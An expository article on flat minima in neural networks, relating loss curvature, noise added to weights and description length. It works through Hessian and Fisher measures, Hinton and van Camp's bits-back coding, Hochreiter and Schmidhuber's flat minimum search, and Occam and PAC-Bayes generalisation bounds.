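# Flat minima and the information content of noisy neural network weights

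## Loss surfaces, curvature and noise in the weights

A flat minimum of a neural network is a setting of its weights at which the training loss is low and stays low when the weights change slightly. At a sharp minimum, the same small change raises the loss steeply. In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that flat minima give better predictions on new data. Part of their reasoning was that weights which tolerate imprecision take fewer digits to write down. Researchers have argued about the idea ever since, partly because "flat" has several meanings, and partly because the weights of a trained network are fixed numbers, so it is unclear what "the information in them" means. Adding random noise to the weights lets us define this information exactly and relate it to the curvature of the loss.

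### The network and its loss

A network takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of offsets and applies a simple non-linear function to each result. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. All the weights and offsets together form a vector w with k entries. For a given architecture, w determines everything the network computes. If the network is a classifier, its last layer produces one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities p(y | x, w) for each possible label y.

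The cross-entropy loss adds up, over the N training examples, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label:

L(w) = − Σₙ log p(yₙ | xₙ, w)

With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats, and one bit is 0.693 nats. A correct label adds 0.01 nats to the loss if the network gives it probability 0.99, and 0.69 nats if the network gives it probability 0.5. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images. A network that gives every class probability 0.1 has a loss of log 10 = 2.303 nats per image, or about 115,000 nats for the whole training set. Many authors divide the loss by N, which leaves the minima in the same place but divides every measure of curvature by N, here 50,000.

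The loss can be pictured as the height of a surface over the k-dimensional space of weights. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly moves w a short way downhill, using gradients from small batches of examples. A minimum is a point from which no small movement goes down. With cross-entropy, once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its scores usually lowers the loss further, so the loss approaches zero without reaching it. In practice, "the minimum" is the point where training stopped, with a gradient close to zero.

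### Why test error needs explaining

Networks are trained so that they can label new images. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, give the standard definitions. The training error is the fraction of training examples that a classifier gets wrong. The true risk is the probability that it gets a fresh example from the same source wrong, which can be estimated with a held-out test set. The generalisation gap is the difference between the true risk and the training error. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, instead use test loss minus training loss. The two measures can disagree because a classifier that makes few mistakes may still have a high test loss if it makes them with great confidence.

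Classical learning theory bounds the gap using the flexibility of the whole class of functions a learning method can choose from. If the class is too rigid to fit arbitrary labels, the gap will be small given enough data. This argument does not cover large networks, because they can fit arbitrary labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a network with 1,649,402 weights on CIFAR-10, about 33 weights for every training image. Without any regularisation (techniques that discourage overfitting), it correctly classified all the training images and 85.75% of the test images. They then replaced the training labels with random ones and trained again with the same settings. The network again fitted every training label, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about the same as guessing among ten classes.

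The architecture and the training error were the same in both runs, so neither can explain the difference in test error. Regularisation does not explain much of it either, since two standard techniques raised accuracy on the true labels only to 89.05%. The runs differed in their data and, as a result, in the weights that training reached. Researchers therefore look for a property of the individual solution that separates good minima from bad ones, and flatness is one of the oldest candidates.

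### Curvature, and what noise costs

Near any point w, a quadratic function of the displacement d approximates the loss:

L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + gᵀd + ½ dᵀHd

Here g is the gradient and H is the Hessian, the k-by-k matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. At a minimum g is zero and only the last term remains. The Hessian has k perpendicular eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue λ that gives the curvature in that direction. A step of length t along an eigenvector raises the loss by ½λt². A step of 0.1 therefore raises the loss by 0.5 nats if λ is 100, but by only 0.005 nats if λ is 1. Trained networks have many directions in which a step barely raises the loss. *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019) cites earlier work that found most of the eigenvalues at a minimum to be close to zero.

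Now let the step be random. Draw d from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix S. The gradient term averages to zero. For the quadratic term, note that dᵀHd equals tr(H d dᵀ), where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The average of d dᵀ is S, so the average loss is

E L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + ½ tr(HS)

When every weight receives independent noise of variance σ², the rise is ½σ² tr(H), half the variance times the sum of the eigenvalues.

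Zhang, Li and Ju (2023), in *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*, derived the half-trace formula for noise of any covariance and tested it on fine-tuned networks. They added Gaussian noise to the final weights and found that the average rise in loss over 100 draws differed from ½σ² tr(H) by less than 3%. The formula may not be as accurate for other networks or noise levels. Kamber and Parhi (2025), in *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization*, cite work by Jules and colleagues in which the quadratic approximation failed near a minimum of a cross-entropy loss. Measuring the rise in loss directly avoids this approximation. Cheng and colleagues do this with noise proportional to the size of each weight, and divide the average rise by σ². As σ shrinks, their measure tends to half the trace of a correspondingly rescaled Hessian. At larger σ, it also reflects features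 of the loss surface that second derivatives at the minimum don't capture.

### Four meanings of flatness

Comparing two minima requires reducing the Hessian's k eigenvalues to a single number. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) set out the main ways to do this in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*.

- The largest eigenvalue of H is the curvature in the steepest direction.
- The trace of H adds up the curvature in all directions. By the half-trace formula, it fixes the average cost of equal noise on every weight.
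- The worst loss in a ball is the largest rise within some distance r of the minimum. In the quadratic approximation it equals ½r² times the largest eigenvalue, so for small balls it ranks minima in the same way as that eigenvalue. Dinh and colleagues also divide it by one plus the loss at the minimum.
- The volume of the low-loss region is the size of the connected region around the minimum in which the loss stays within some ε of its lowest value. In the quadratic approximation this region is an ellipsoid whose half-width along each eigenvector is √(2ε/λ). Its volume is therefore proportional to one over the square root of det H, the product of the eigenvalues.

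All but the last are measures of sharpness, so lower means flatter, while a larger volume means flatter. They can rank the same two minima differently even when there are only two weights and the loss is exactly quadratic:

| Measure | Minimum A (eigenvalues 100 and 1) | Minimum B (eigenvalues 60 and 60) | Flatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 100 | 60 | B |
| Trace | 101 | 120 | A |
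| Worst rise within distance 0.1 | 0.5 nats | 0.3 nats | B |
| Area where the rise is under 0.5 nats | 0.314 | 0.052 | A |

Measures of flatness can disagree more when a network has more weights. If no eigenvalue is negative, the trace is between the largest eigenvalue and k times that eigenvalue, where k is the number of weights and may be in the millions. A random step in so many dimensions has only a tiny component along the steepest direction, whereas a worst-case search looks for that direction. Volume is also hard to measure, because an eigenvalue of zero makes the ellipsoid infinitely long. With most eigenvalues near zero, the true volume depends on how the loss behaves far outside the range of the quadratic approximation.

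The disagreement also appears in simple trainable models. Kamber and Parhi study matrix factorisation, in effect a network without non-linear functions whose weight matrices must multiply to a given target. For a target with 11, 2 and 1 on its diagonal, they give a two-matrix solution whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is 44, the lowest that any exact solution can have. Its trace is about 201, while another exact solution has the same largest eigenvalue and a trace of 168. A minimum can therefore be as flat as possible by one measure and not by the other. Both solutions compute the same function and so have the same test error, which suggests that the trace may be an unreliable guide to test error. Kamber and Parhi say that there is no consensus in the literature on what flatness means.

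### Code length and KL divergence

In information theory, if sender and receiver agree in advance on a probability for each possible message, the best code uses a length of about −log p for a message of probability p. A message with probability 1/8 therefore takes three bits. The cross-entropy loss is the length of the code needed to send the training labels to somebody who already has the images and the network. Without the network, the CIFAR-10 labels take the 115,000 nats computed above, about 166,000 bits or 21 kilobytes. The network's 1.65 million weights, at the usual 32 bits each, take about 53 million bits, over 300 times as much. Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019) point out in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* that this imbalance is typical. It is an obvious obstacle for any claim that trained networks are short descriptions of their data.

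The entropy of a distribution is the average code length of a message drawn from it, using the code that suits it best. For ten equally likely labels the entropy is 2.303 nats. For a label that is "cat" with probability 0.9 and "dog" with probability 0.1 it is 0.325 nats. Anyone who sends such labels with the uniform ten-class code still pays 2.303 nats each, an excess of 1.978. That excess is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), the expected extra cost of coding samples from a distribution Q with a code built for another distribution P:

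KL(Q‖P) = E log(Q/P), averaging over samples from Q

It is never negative, and it is zero only when Q and P are the same.

For weights, P is the coding prior, a distribution over weights fixed before seeing the data, and Q is the noisy-weight distribution, centred on the trained weights. If, for a single weight, P is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and Q is a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation s, the divergence is log(1/s) + s²/2. This is 2.31 nats for s = 0.1 and 0.82 nats for s = 0.5. It grows without limit as s goes to zero, because specifying a real number exactly takes infinitely many digits.

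Adding noise to a weight shortens its description but, by the half-trace formula, raises the average training loss in proportion to the curvature. Increasing s from 0.1 to 0.5 saves 1.49 nats of description. If the curvature in that weight is 1, the loss rises by 0.12 nats, so the change is worthwhile when description length and loss are weighted equally. If the curvature is 100, the loss rises by 12 nats, which far exceeds the saving. Weights with higher curvature therefore tolerate less noise and need more information to describe.

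### The Fisher matrix

KL divergence can also measure how far a network's predictions shift when its weights move. Add up, over the training inputs, the divergence between the predicted label probabilities at w and at w + d. For small d the total is approximately ½ dᵀFd, where F is the Fisher information matrix:

F = Σₙ E (∇log p(y | xₙ, w) ∇log p(y | xₙ, w)ᵀ), with y drawn from the network's own predictions

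*New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (James Martens, 2014) includes the factor of one half in the expansion, while Achille and colleagues omit it, so later constants differ. A two-class example confirms that the factor belongs there. If a single weight is the log-odds of one class and currently equals 0, F is 0.25. Moving the weight by 0.4 should then give a divergence of ½ × 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.02 nats, and the exact value is 0.0199.

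The training labels do not enter F at all. They do enter the Hessian, and the two matrices are related by

H = F + (a sum of residuals times the second derivatives of the network's scores)

For a softmax classifier, the residual for a class is its predicted probability, minus one if that class is correct. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, describe F as the Hessian that the loss would have if the model supplied the labels. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, bound the difference between H and F in terms of the residuals, and the difference vanishes when the model fits the data perfectly.

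It is less clear how good the approximation is when the fit is imperfect. Achille and colleagues treat it as good enough once the network predicts almost all training examples correctly. This seems too generous, because a correct prediction made with probability 0.6 still leaves a residual of 0.4. The bound also concerns the absolute difference between F and H. With cross-entropy, F shrinks roughly in step with the residuals as the predicted probabilities approach zero and one, so a close fit does not guarantee a small relative difference. During training the fit is not yet close, and Dauphin and colleagues found that the leftover term affects the performance of some training methods that penalise curvature.

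Some studies of curvature replace F with the "empirical Fisher", which uses the training labels instead of labels drawn from the model. Kunstner and colleagues warn that it does not generally capture curvature. In least-squares regression, every example's gradient is zero at a perfect fit, so the empirical Fisher is zero there even though the Hessian is not.

### Mutual information, and the question in two parts

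The mutual information between two quantities is the average number of nats by which knowing one shortens the description of the other. For weights w and a dataset D, it is the average KL divergence from the noisy-weight distribution for each dataset to the mixture of those distributions over all datasets. Suppose the centre of a single weight's distribution varies across datasets as a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the noise has standard deviation 0.5. The mutual information is then ½ log(1 + 1/0.25) = 0.805 nats. With the coding prior of the earlier example, which has standard deviation 1, the average divergence is 0.818 nats, slightly higher because that prior does not include the spread added by the noise. Achille and colleagues show that the mixture is always the best coding prior on average. However, computing the mutual information requires a distribution over datasets,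 and most applications have only one dataset.

The old claim about flat minima combines two claims, that weights at flat minima hold little information and that weights holding little information generalise well. Whether the first is true depends on the sense of flatness, the coding prior, and how both are affected by changing the weights without changing the function. On the second, Sterkenburg and colleagues are sceptical of much recent work. They argue that classical theory has a theorem linking the simplicity of a class of functions to a small gap between training and test error, while newer explanations treat a property of the individual trained model, such as a small norm or a short description, as simplicity without a theorem to justify doing so. Some theorems do exist for noisy weights. These are the PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit average test error in terms of training error and KL(Q‖P).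 Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, ask that a bound be not only valid but also rise and fall with the true error when the data, training set size, architecture or training algorithm changes. They also ask that it be reasonably close to the true error, because an error bound of 100% is valid for every classifier but uninformative.

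## Coding arguments for flat minima

*Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) traces the idea that flat minima take little information to describe to Hinton and van Camp (1993) and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1994). In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, Hinton and van Camp calculated how much information it takes to send someone a network with noisy weights. In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber applied similar reasoning to minima and built a training algorithm that looks for flat ones. Both pairs rely on the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. Grünwald and Roos (2019) explain in *Minimum Description Length Revisited* that the principle takes the shortest description of a data set to be its best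 explanation.

### The two-part code and weight decay

Hinton and van Camp imagine a sender who has the training inputs and the correct outputs, and a receiver who has only the inputs. Both know the network's architecture in advance. The sender trains the network, then transmits its weights and the misfit for each training example, which is the difference between the correct output and the network's output. The receiver runs the network on the inputs and adds the misfits to its outputs, recovering the correct outputs exactly. The description length of this two-part code is the combined length of the encoded weights and misfits. A more complex network usually shortens the encoding of the misfits but takes longer to describe.

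Both parts consist of real numbers, so the sender has to round them to some tolerance t. Suppose the code for misfits assumes a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. A rounded misfit v then has a probability of about t times the Gaussian density at v, and costs

−log t + log σ + ½ log 2π + v²/2σ²

Only the last term depends on the misfit, so for a given σ the shortest code comes from minimising the squared error. If the sender codes the weights in the same way, using a standard deviation σ_w, the quantity to minimise is

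C = Σ misfit²/2σ² + Σ w²/2σ_w²

This is weight decay, a standard training method that adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. Hinton and van Camp see its success as support for even this crude use of the principle.

Weight decay is a crude coding scheme because it gives every weight the same tolerance. With σ_w = 1, a weight of 1 takes 8.33 nats to encode at a tolerance of 0.001 and 3.72 nats at a tolerance of 0.1. Weight decay treats −log t as a constant, so it leaves out this saving of 4.61 nats. Hinton and van Camp call this "a terrible waste of bits", since a network takes much less information to describe if some of its weights, those along which the loss is flat, can be very imprecise without affecting its predictions much.

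### Noisy weights and bits back

Their solution gives each weight its own Gaussian distribution, with a mean and a variance that training adjusts together. These distributions make up the noisy-weight distribution Q. At first sight this makes the message longer, because the sender now has two numbers per weight to transmit instead of one. The "bits back" argument shows that it doesn't:

1. The sender uses a supply of random bits to draw a precise value w from Q, rounded to a very fine tolerance t.
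2. The sender transmits w using the coding prior P, at a cost of −log t − log P(w).
3. The sender transmits the misfits of the network that has these drawn weights.
4. The receiver reconstructs the correct outputs, runs the same learning algorithm on them and obtains Q.
5. Knowing both Q and w, the receiver works out which random bits the sender used. They amount to −log t − log Q(w) nats.

The random bits could be a useful message, such as a compressed file the sender needed to transmit anyway, so Hinton and van Camp subtract them from the code length. The tolerance cancels out, leaving log Q(w) − log P(w), which averages to KL(Q‖P) over draws from Q.

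In the earlier example, P has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Q has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. With a tolerance of t = 0.001, the sender sends 8.45 nats on average and recovers 7.63, for a net message length of 0.82 nats. Making the tolerance ten times finer adds 2.30 nats to both the amount sent and the amount recovered, so the net length stays the same. The scheme requires the receiver to repeat the training exactly. If the starting weights are random, the sender can communicate them by the same method without adding to the net length.

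Noise in the weights lengthens the description of the misfits, because the expected squared error is the squared error of the average output plus the variance of the output. Hinton and van Camp calculate both terms exactly for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs, using precomputed tables. They avoid linear approximations, which work only for small amounts of noise, because they wanted to allow very noisy weights. Their cost function therefore contains no Hessian, and the half-trace formula matches it only when the noise is small.

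Hinton and van Camp assume that the noise in different weights is independent. If the low-loss region runs diagonally, so that two weights can change a lot together but not separately, independent noise cannot cover it, and the code length of the weights overstates the information in them. Hinton and van Camp recognised this and expected training to move towards solutions where independent noise fits well, but they were still running simulations to check.

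### The peptide experiment

Hinton and van Camp tested the method on a task with very little data, predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 measurements of each. They had 105 molecules for training and 420 for testing. Their network had four hidden units and 521 weights, about five per training example. Their coding prior was a mixture of five Gaussians, whose means, variances and proportions they adjusted during training. They divided the network's squared error on the test set by the squared error from always guessing the average test answer, so a score of 1 means the network did no better than that guess.

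| Method | Relative test error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression, no penalty | 35.6 |
| Linear regression, penalty chosen using the test data | 0.291 |
| Network, no noise or penalty | 0.967 |
| Network, weight decay chosen using training data only | 0.317 |
| Network, gradually increased weight decay chosen using the test data | 0.291 |
| Network, noisy weights | 0.286 |

The noisy-weight result comes from the run with the lowest description length out of five. Limiting the information in the weights clearly helped, but the advantage over ordinary weight decay is small and comes from a single split of one dataset. Penalised linear regression did nearly as well, so a non-linear network may have added little on this task, although the regression's penalty was chosen using the test data.

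A bigger problem is that the noisy network in the table had a longer description than a network whose weights, apart from the output offset, were all equal and negative. This second network gave the average training answer for every molecule and had a relative error of about 1. When Hinton and van Camp included the full description length of the weights from the start, training quickly led to this solution. To avoid it, they multiplied that length by 0.05 at first and raised the factor to 1 in steps. They call the outcome "a serious embarrassment" for the MDL principle or for their way of describing the weights.

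Their formula suggests why it happened. With N training examples and the best choice of σ, the code length of the misfits is a constant plus (N/2) times the log of the mean squared misfit. If the training error fell to 0.286 of its original value, as the test error did, the network would save 52.5 × log(1/0.286), or 66 nats. The 521 weights would then be worth sending only if they took less than 0.13 nats each to encode. Even if the training error fell to a tenth, the limit would be only 0.23 nats per weight. With so few examples, a useful network can easily take more nats to describe than it saves.

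### Boxes of acceptable weights

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber start by choosing a tolerable training error. They call a weight vector acceptable if its error is no higher than this, and define a flat minimum as a large connected region of acceptable weight vectors. Of the four meanings of flatness above, this is the volume of the low-loss region. The region may have a complicated shape, so they look for a box inside it, centred on the current weights and with edges parallel to the weight axes. The half-width Δᵢ says how far weight i can move in either direction while all the other weights also move anywhere within their own half-widths. The description length of the weights, up to a constant, is then

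B = −Σᵢ log Δᵢ

A wide box gives a low B because the receiver needs only a rough value for each weight.

Measuring the box directly would require checking the error at an enormous number of points. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber instead use a linear approximation to the network's outputs. Let sᵢ be the sensitivity of the outputs to weight i, the square root of Σₘ (∂oₘ/∂wᵢ)², where oₘ is the m-th output. Two conditions then determine the box:

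- Flatness condition 1: the squared change in the outputs stays below a small number ε, even if every weight moves to the edge of the box and all the effects add up.
- Flatness condition 2: moving any one weight to the edge of the box changes the outputs by the same amount, so Δᵢsᵢ is the same for every weight.

Condition 2 makes the box equally flat in every weight direction, with narrow edges for sensitive weights and wide edges for the rest. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber say that without it, the method would only reduce the outputs' sensitivity in the ordinary way. They also say that, for a given box volume, the condition minimises the expected description length of the box's centre.

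For a network with k weights and one output, the two conditions give Δᵢ = √ε/(k sᵢ). With ε = 0.01 and two weights of sensitivities 10 and 0.1, the half-widths are 0.005 and 0.5, and B is 5.99 nats. If both sensitivities were 1, both half-widths would be 0.05 and B would be the same. But if the loss is half the squared error on one perfectly fitted example, the Hessian trace is 100.01 in the first case and 2 in the second. The two minima are equally flat by the box method, which measures volume, but the first is about fifty times sharper by the trace.

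With several outputs, the description length becomes

B = Σᵢ log sᵢ + (k/2) log Σₘ (Σᵢ |∂oₘ/∂wᵢ|/sᵢ)² − (k/2) log ε

The algorithm, called flat minimum search, uses gradient descent to minimise the training error plus λB, where λ is positive. The first term of B rewards low sensitivity. Because the logarithm is steepest near zero, this term's gradient is strongest for weights that already have little effect, and many of them end up with none. *Feature extraction through LOCOCODE* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1998) explains that the second term penalises hidden units that influence the outputs in similar ways. With one output, this term is constant. The last term is always constant, so ε does not affect the gradient.

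The gradient of B involves second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A full matrix of these would have k² entries for each output. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber avoid building this matrix by using a method of Pearlmutter and Møller that computes its product with a vector directly. A training step then takes time proportional to k, as in ordinary backpropagation.

The algorithm adjusts λ during training to bring the error down to a tolerable level and keep it there. Choosing that level means deciding how much accuracy to give up for a shorter description, and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber acknowledge that there is no best way to choose it in advance. In a faster version, they train with plain backpropagation until the error is tolerable, then switch on the penalty.

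B also stops behaving like a code length when a weight has almost no effect. As the weight's sensitivity approaches zero, its half-width grows without limit and B falls without limit, whereas a real message can shrink by at most the number of bits used to send that weight.

### The disagreement over priors

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber present their method as an improvement on Hinton and van Camp's because it does not require a "good" prior over weights. The journal version, *Flat Minima* (1997), says the method instead uses a prior over input-output functions that takes the architecture and training set into account.

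But the box cost does imply a prior over weights. Suppose that Q is uniform over the box and that P is uniform between −R and R for every weight, with R large enough to contain the box. Then

KL(Q‖P) = Σᵢ log(R/Δᵢ) = B + k log R

So B is the bits-back code length for uniform distributions, up to an additive constant. Under this prior, a box of a given size takes the same number of nats to encode anywhere in the range. A Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1 adds w²/2 nats, so a weight of 30 takes 450 nats more to encode than a weight of 0. In one of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's experiments, their algorithm switched off an unneeded hidden unit with connections of −30, which they contrast with the behaviour of weight decay.

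The contrast is also weaker than it looks because Hinton and van Camp fitted their prior during training instead of fixing it in advance. They called it "a funny kind of prior" and did not count the nats needed to send its parameters. This is reasonable for a single Gaussian, which has two parameters. But the mixture in the peptide experiment had fourteen free parameters, which at 3 nats each would have added 42 nats, a large amount relative to the 66 nats estimated above. The choice of prior matters in both methods, and neither fully accounts for it.

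### Why a flat region might predict well

Besides using the MDL principle, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tried to show in *Flat Minima* that flat minima lead to little overfitting. They based this argument on a variant of the Gibbs algorithm. A Gibbs algorithm draws weights at random with probability proportional to exp(−aE), where E is the error and a is a positive constant, so weights with a lower error are more likely.

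Hochreiter and Schmidhuber compare the distribution over weights that a learning algorithm produces from the training set with the one it would produce from the complete noisy relation that the training set samples. They define the overfitting error as the KL divergence from the first distribution to the second. If both distributions have the Gibbs form, the log of their ratio is, up to an additive constant, the Gibbs parameter *a* times the generalisation gap, which is the error on the complete data minus the error on the training set. They therefore measure the overfitting of a box in weight space as *a* times the average gap within the box.

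Two assumptions connect this gap to flatness. The first is that every minimum of the training error is close to a peak of the distribution that the complete data would give, and the second is that these peaks are not sharp. If both hold, a large box around a training minimum should contain many weights that also do well on new data. The argument depends mostly on these assumptions, and the training set alone cannot confirm either one.

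If the loss on new data has the same shape as the training loss but its minimum is in a slightly different place, a shift of a given size raises the loss less at a flat minimum than at a sharp one. But the size of the shift may itself depend on the curvature. In classical statistics, when the model has the right form and there are many examples per weight, the data determine a weight more precisely when its curvature λ is higher, and the average squared shift is about 1/λ. The expected extra loss is then ½λ × 1/λ, or half a nat per weight, whatever the curvature, so flat minima have no advantage in that setting. Large networks are far from that setting, so the calculation does not rule out an advantage for flat minima there, but it shows that tolerance to small changes in the weights does not by itself establish a low test error.

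### Experiments with flat minimum search

The simplest test was to decide whether the first coordinate of a point in a plane was above zero. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber gave 5% of the points the wrong class and added noise to the coordinates, so even the best possible classifier would have an error rate of 9.27%. They trained ten pairs of networks on 200 points, using backpropagation for one network in each pair and flat minimum search for the other, with the same starting weights. On 120,000 test points, backpropagation's error rate was on average 1.22 percentage points above the best possible (range 1.10 to 1.37), and flat minimum search's was 0.08 points above it (range 0.00 to 0.25). Flat minimum search left one working hidden unit and ignored the irrelevant second coordinate. The improvement was large and consistent, but backpropagation had no protection against overfitting, and the task's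 true rule needs only one unit.

In a broader comparison, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tested flat minimum search against backpropagation, weight decay and optimal brain surgeon, which uses second derivatives to decide which weights to remove. The task was to predict changes in the DAX, the German stock index. The quarterly data had 24 training and 68 test examples, the monthly data 228 and 100, and the weekly data 320 and 100. The score was the sum of the changes that a network confidently predicted correctly, minus the sum of those it confidently got wrong, divided by the sum of all changes. Flat minimum search scored up to 63% higher than the best competitor. This is weak evidence, because 63% was the largest improvement across three datasets with three confidence thresholds each, and the test sets are small for data as noisy as stock prices.

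Hochreiter and Schmidhuber later applied flat minimum search to autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their inputs. *Unsupervised coding with Lococode* (1997) used 5-by-5 images containing random combinations of ten possible bars. Starting with 25 hidden units, flat minimum search removed 15 and turned each of the remaining ten into a detector for one bar. Its average squared error was 0.11 on the training images and 0.15 on new ones. Backpropagation had a test error of 0.20 with 25 hidden units, 0.22 with 15 and 0.27 with 10, so giving it a smaller network did not reproduce the benefit.

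In the same paper, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tested flat minimum search on spoken vowels, with 528 training and 462 test examples from different speakers. They used it to learn a representation of the sounds, then trained an ordinary classifier on that representation. The average error rate was 42%, against 49% to 56% for standard multi-layer networks on the original data and 42% for the best of the other methods in their comparison. However, the classifier used plain backpropagation and still overfitted, so the result is evidence that the learned representation helps, but little evidence about whether a classifier at a flat minimum generalises better.

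In all of these experiments, the penalty enlarged the box but also removed units and reduced the outputs' sensitivity. Any of these changes could have lowered the test error, and the experiments do not separate their effects.

### From a short code to a low test error

A counting argument, also known as an Occam bound, directly links code length to test error. If a classifier chosen before seeing the data has true risk greater than r, it correctly labels N independent training examples with probability at most (1 − r)ᴺ ≤ e^(−rN). A bad classifier is therefore unlikely to get a perfect training score. But one in a long list of candidates might do so by luck, so we add up the probabilities for the whole list.

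A code lets us divide the total allowed probability of failure, δ, unequally among the candidates. A classifier with a code length of ℓ nats gets the share δe^(−ℓ). The shares add up to at most δ because, in any usable code, the values of e^(−ℓ) sum to at most 1. Grünwald and Roos state the same condition for two-part codes, which need a countable set of rounded parameter values with probabilities that sum to 1. Setting e^(−rN) equal to the classifier's share gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier on the list that makes no training errors satisfies

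true risk ≤ (ℓ + log(1/δ))/N

For classifiers that do make training errors, a similar argument using Hoeffding's inequality gives

true risk ≤ training error + √((ℓ + log(1/δ))/2N)

The CIFAR-10 network described earlier had no training errors and a test error of 14.25%. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound would match that test error if the network's code length were 7,122 nats, which is about 1.3 kilobytes, or 0.004 nats per weight. If the code is longer than 50,000 nats, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The training labels take 115,000 nats, so for the bound to guarantee anything, the weights must take less than half as much as the labels. This gives a definite meaning to Hinton and van Camp's opening claim that networks generalise well when the weights contain much less information than the training outputs.

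The bound also correctly gives no guarantee for a network that has memorised random labels. Given the images, such a network reproduces all the labels. No code chosen in advance can describe random labels in fewer than 115,000 nats on average, so the network's description must be at least about that long, which puts the bound above 200%.

This protection disappears if we choose the code after seeing the data. We could give the network with the memorised labels a probability of one half, which is a code length of 0.69 nats. The formula would then limit its true risk to 0.007%, although its test error was 90.22%. This limit is invalid because we assigned the classifier a large share of the allowed failure probability on the basis that it fitted the data. We can still adapt the code to the data if we include the choice of code in the code length. Picking one of 1,000 codes agreed in advance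 adds log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. For the same reason, Hinton and van Camp's fitted prior could support a guarantee only if the code length included the prior's parameters.

The bound holds for any code chosen before we see the training data, even one that gives complicated networks short descriptions. It is useful only if a network with a short description also fits the training data, which depends on how well the code suits the problem. Flatness helps only if the code gives shorter descriptions to weights that tolerate imprecision.

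The shortest description also does not always give the lowest test error. The useless peptide network had a very short description and guessed the average, so its error should be about as high on training data as on new data, with a small generalisation gap. Grünwald and Roos report that MDL methods can perform suboptimally when every available model is wrong, unless the methods are modified.

To apply the counting bound to a flat minimum, the sender can round the weights more coarsely but must also tell the receiver the precision used. Choosing separately among 16 levels of precision for each of the CIFAR-10 network's 1.65 million weights would add 2.77 nats per weight, about 4.6 million nats in total. Bits-back coding avoids this overhead, but its net code length, KL(Q‖P), applies to a whole distribution of networks, while the counting bound applies to individual classifiers on a list.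 PAC-Bayes bounds extend the guarantee to such distributions.

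## How noise gives a deterministic network a finite information content

Bits-back coding and PAC-Bayes bounds both need a distribution over weights, but ordinary training returns a single weight vector. The mutual information between weights and dataset is the obvious measure of how much information that vector contains about the data, but for fixed weights it is either infinite or the same for almost every network. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, and later Achille and colleagues, avoid this problem by asking how much noise the trained weights would tolerate.

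### Why fixed weights give no useful answer

If training is deterministic, the dataset D fixes the weights w exactly. If the weights also vary continuously with the data, I(w; D) is infinite, because each weight has infinitely many digits and the data determine all of them. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019) gives an example in which a learner picks the parameter value that minimises a random loss. A standard bound on the generalisation gap uses I(w; D), so it does not apply to this learner.

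Computers store weights to finite precision, which makes the mutual information finite but no more useful. It then equals the entropy of the weights. If no two datasets lead to the same weights, it also equals the entropy of the dataset, whatever the network has learned.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, describe the same two outcomes for the mutual information between a network's inputs and its activations, the outputs of its layers. It is infinite when the inputs and the non-linear functions are continuous. When the inputs are discrete and the non-linear functions are strictly increasing, it equals the entropy of the inputs for all but a negligible set of weights. One of their examples has 4,096 equally likely inputs, so the mutual information is log 4,096 = 8.3 nats both before and after training. *Opening the Black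 Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) adds that shuffling the input patterns leaves mutual information unchanged, so for a deterministic rule it cannot be used to distinguish a simple function from an essentially random one.

Noise makes the mutual information finite. In the one-weight example of the first section, it was 0.805 nats with noise of standard deviation 0.5. It would be 2.31 nats with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 6.91 nats with 0.001. If we choose the noise arbitrarily, the result therefore depends more on our choice than on the network.

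Researchers have chosen the noise in several ways. Goldfeld and colleagues add equal Gaussian noise to every hidden unit and treat it as part of the network's operation. On the MNIST handwritten digits, noise of standard deviation 0.1 barely changed the number of validation errors (51 on average, against 50 without noise), but noise of 0.5 raised it to about 2,200. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) adds noise to the final weights only as a step in a proof. *On Leave-One-Out Conditional Mutual Information For Generalization* (2022) adapts the noise to the loss surface instead of adding equal noise to every weight, because some weights affect the loss much less than others.

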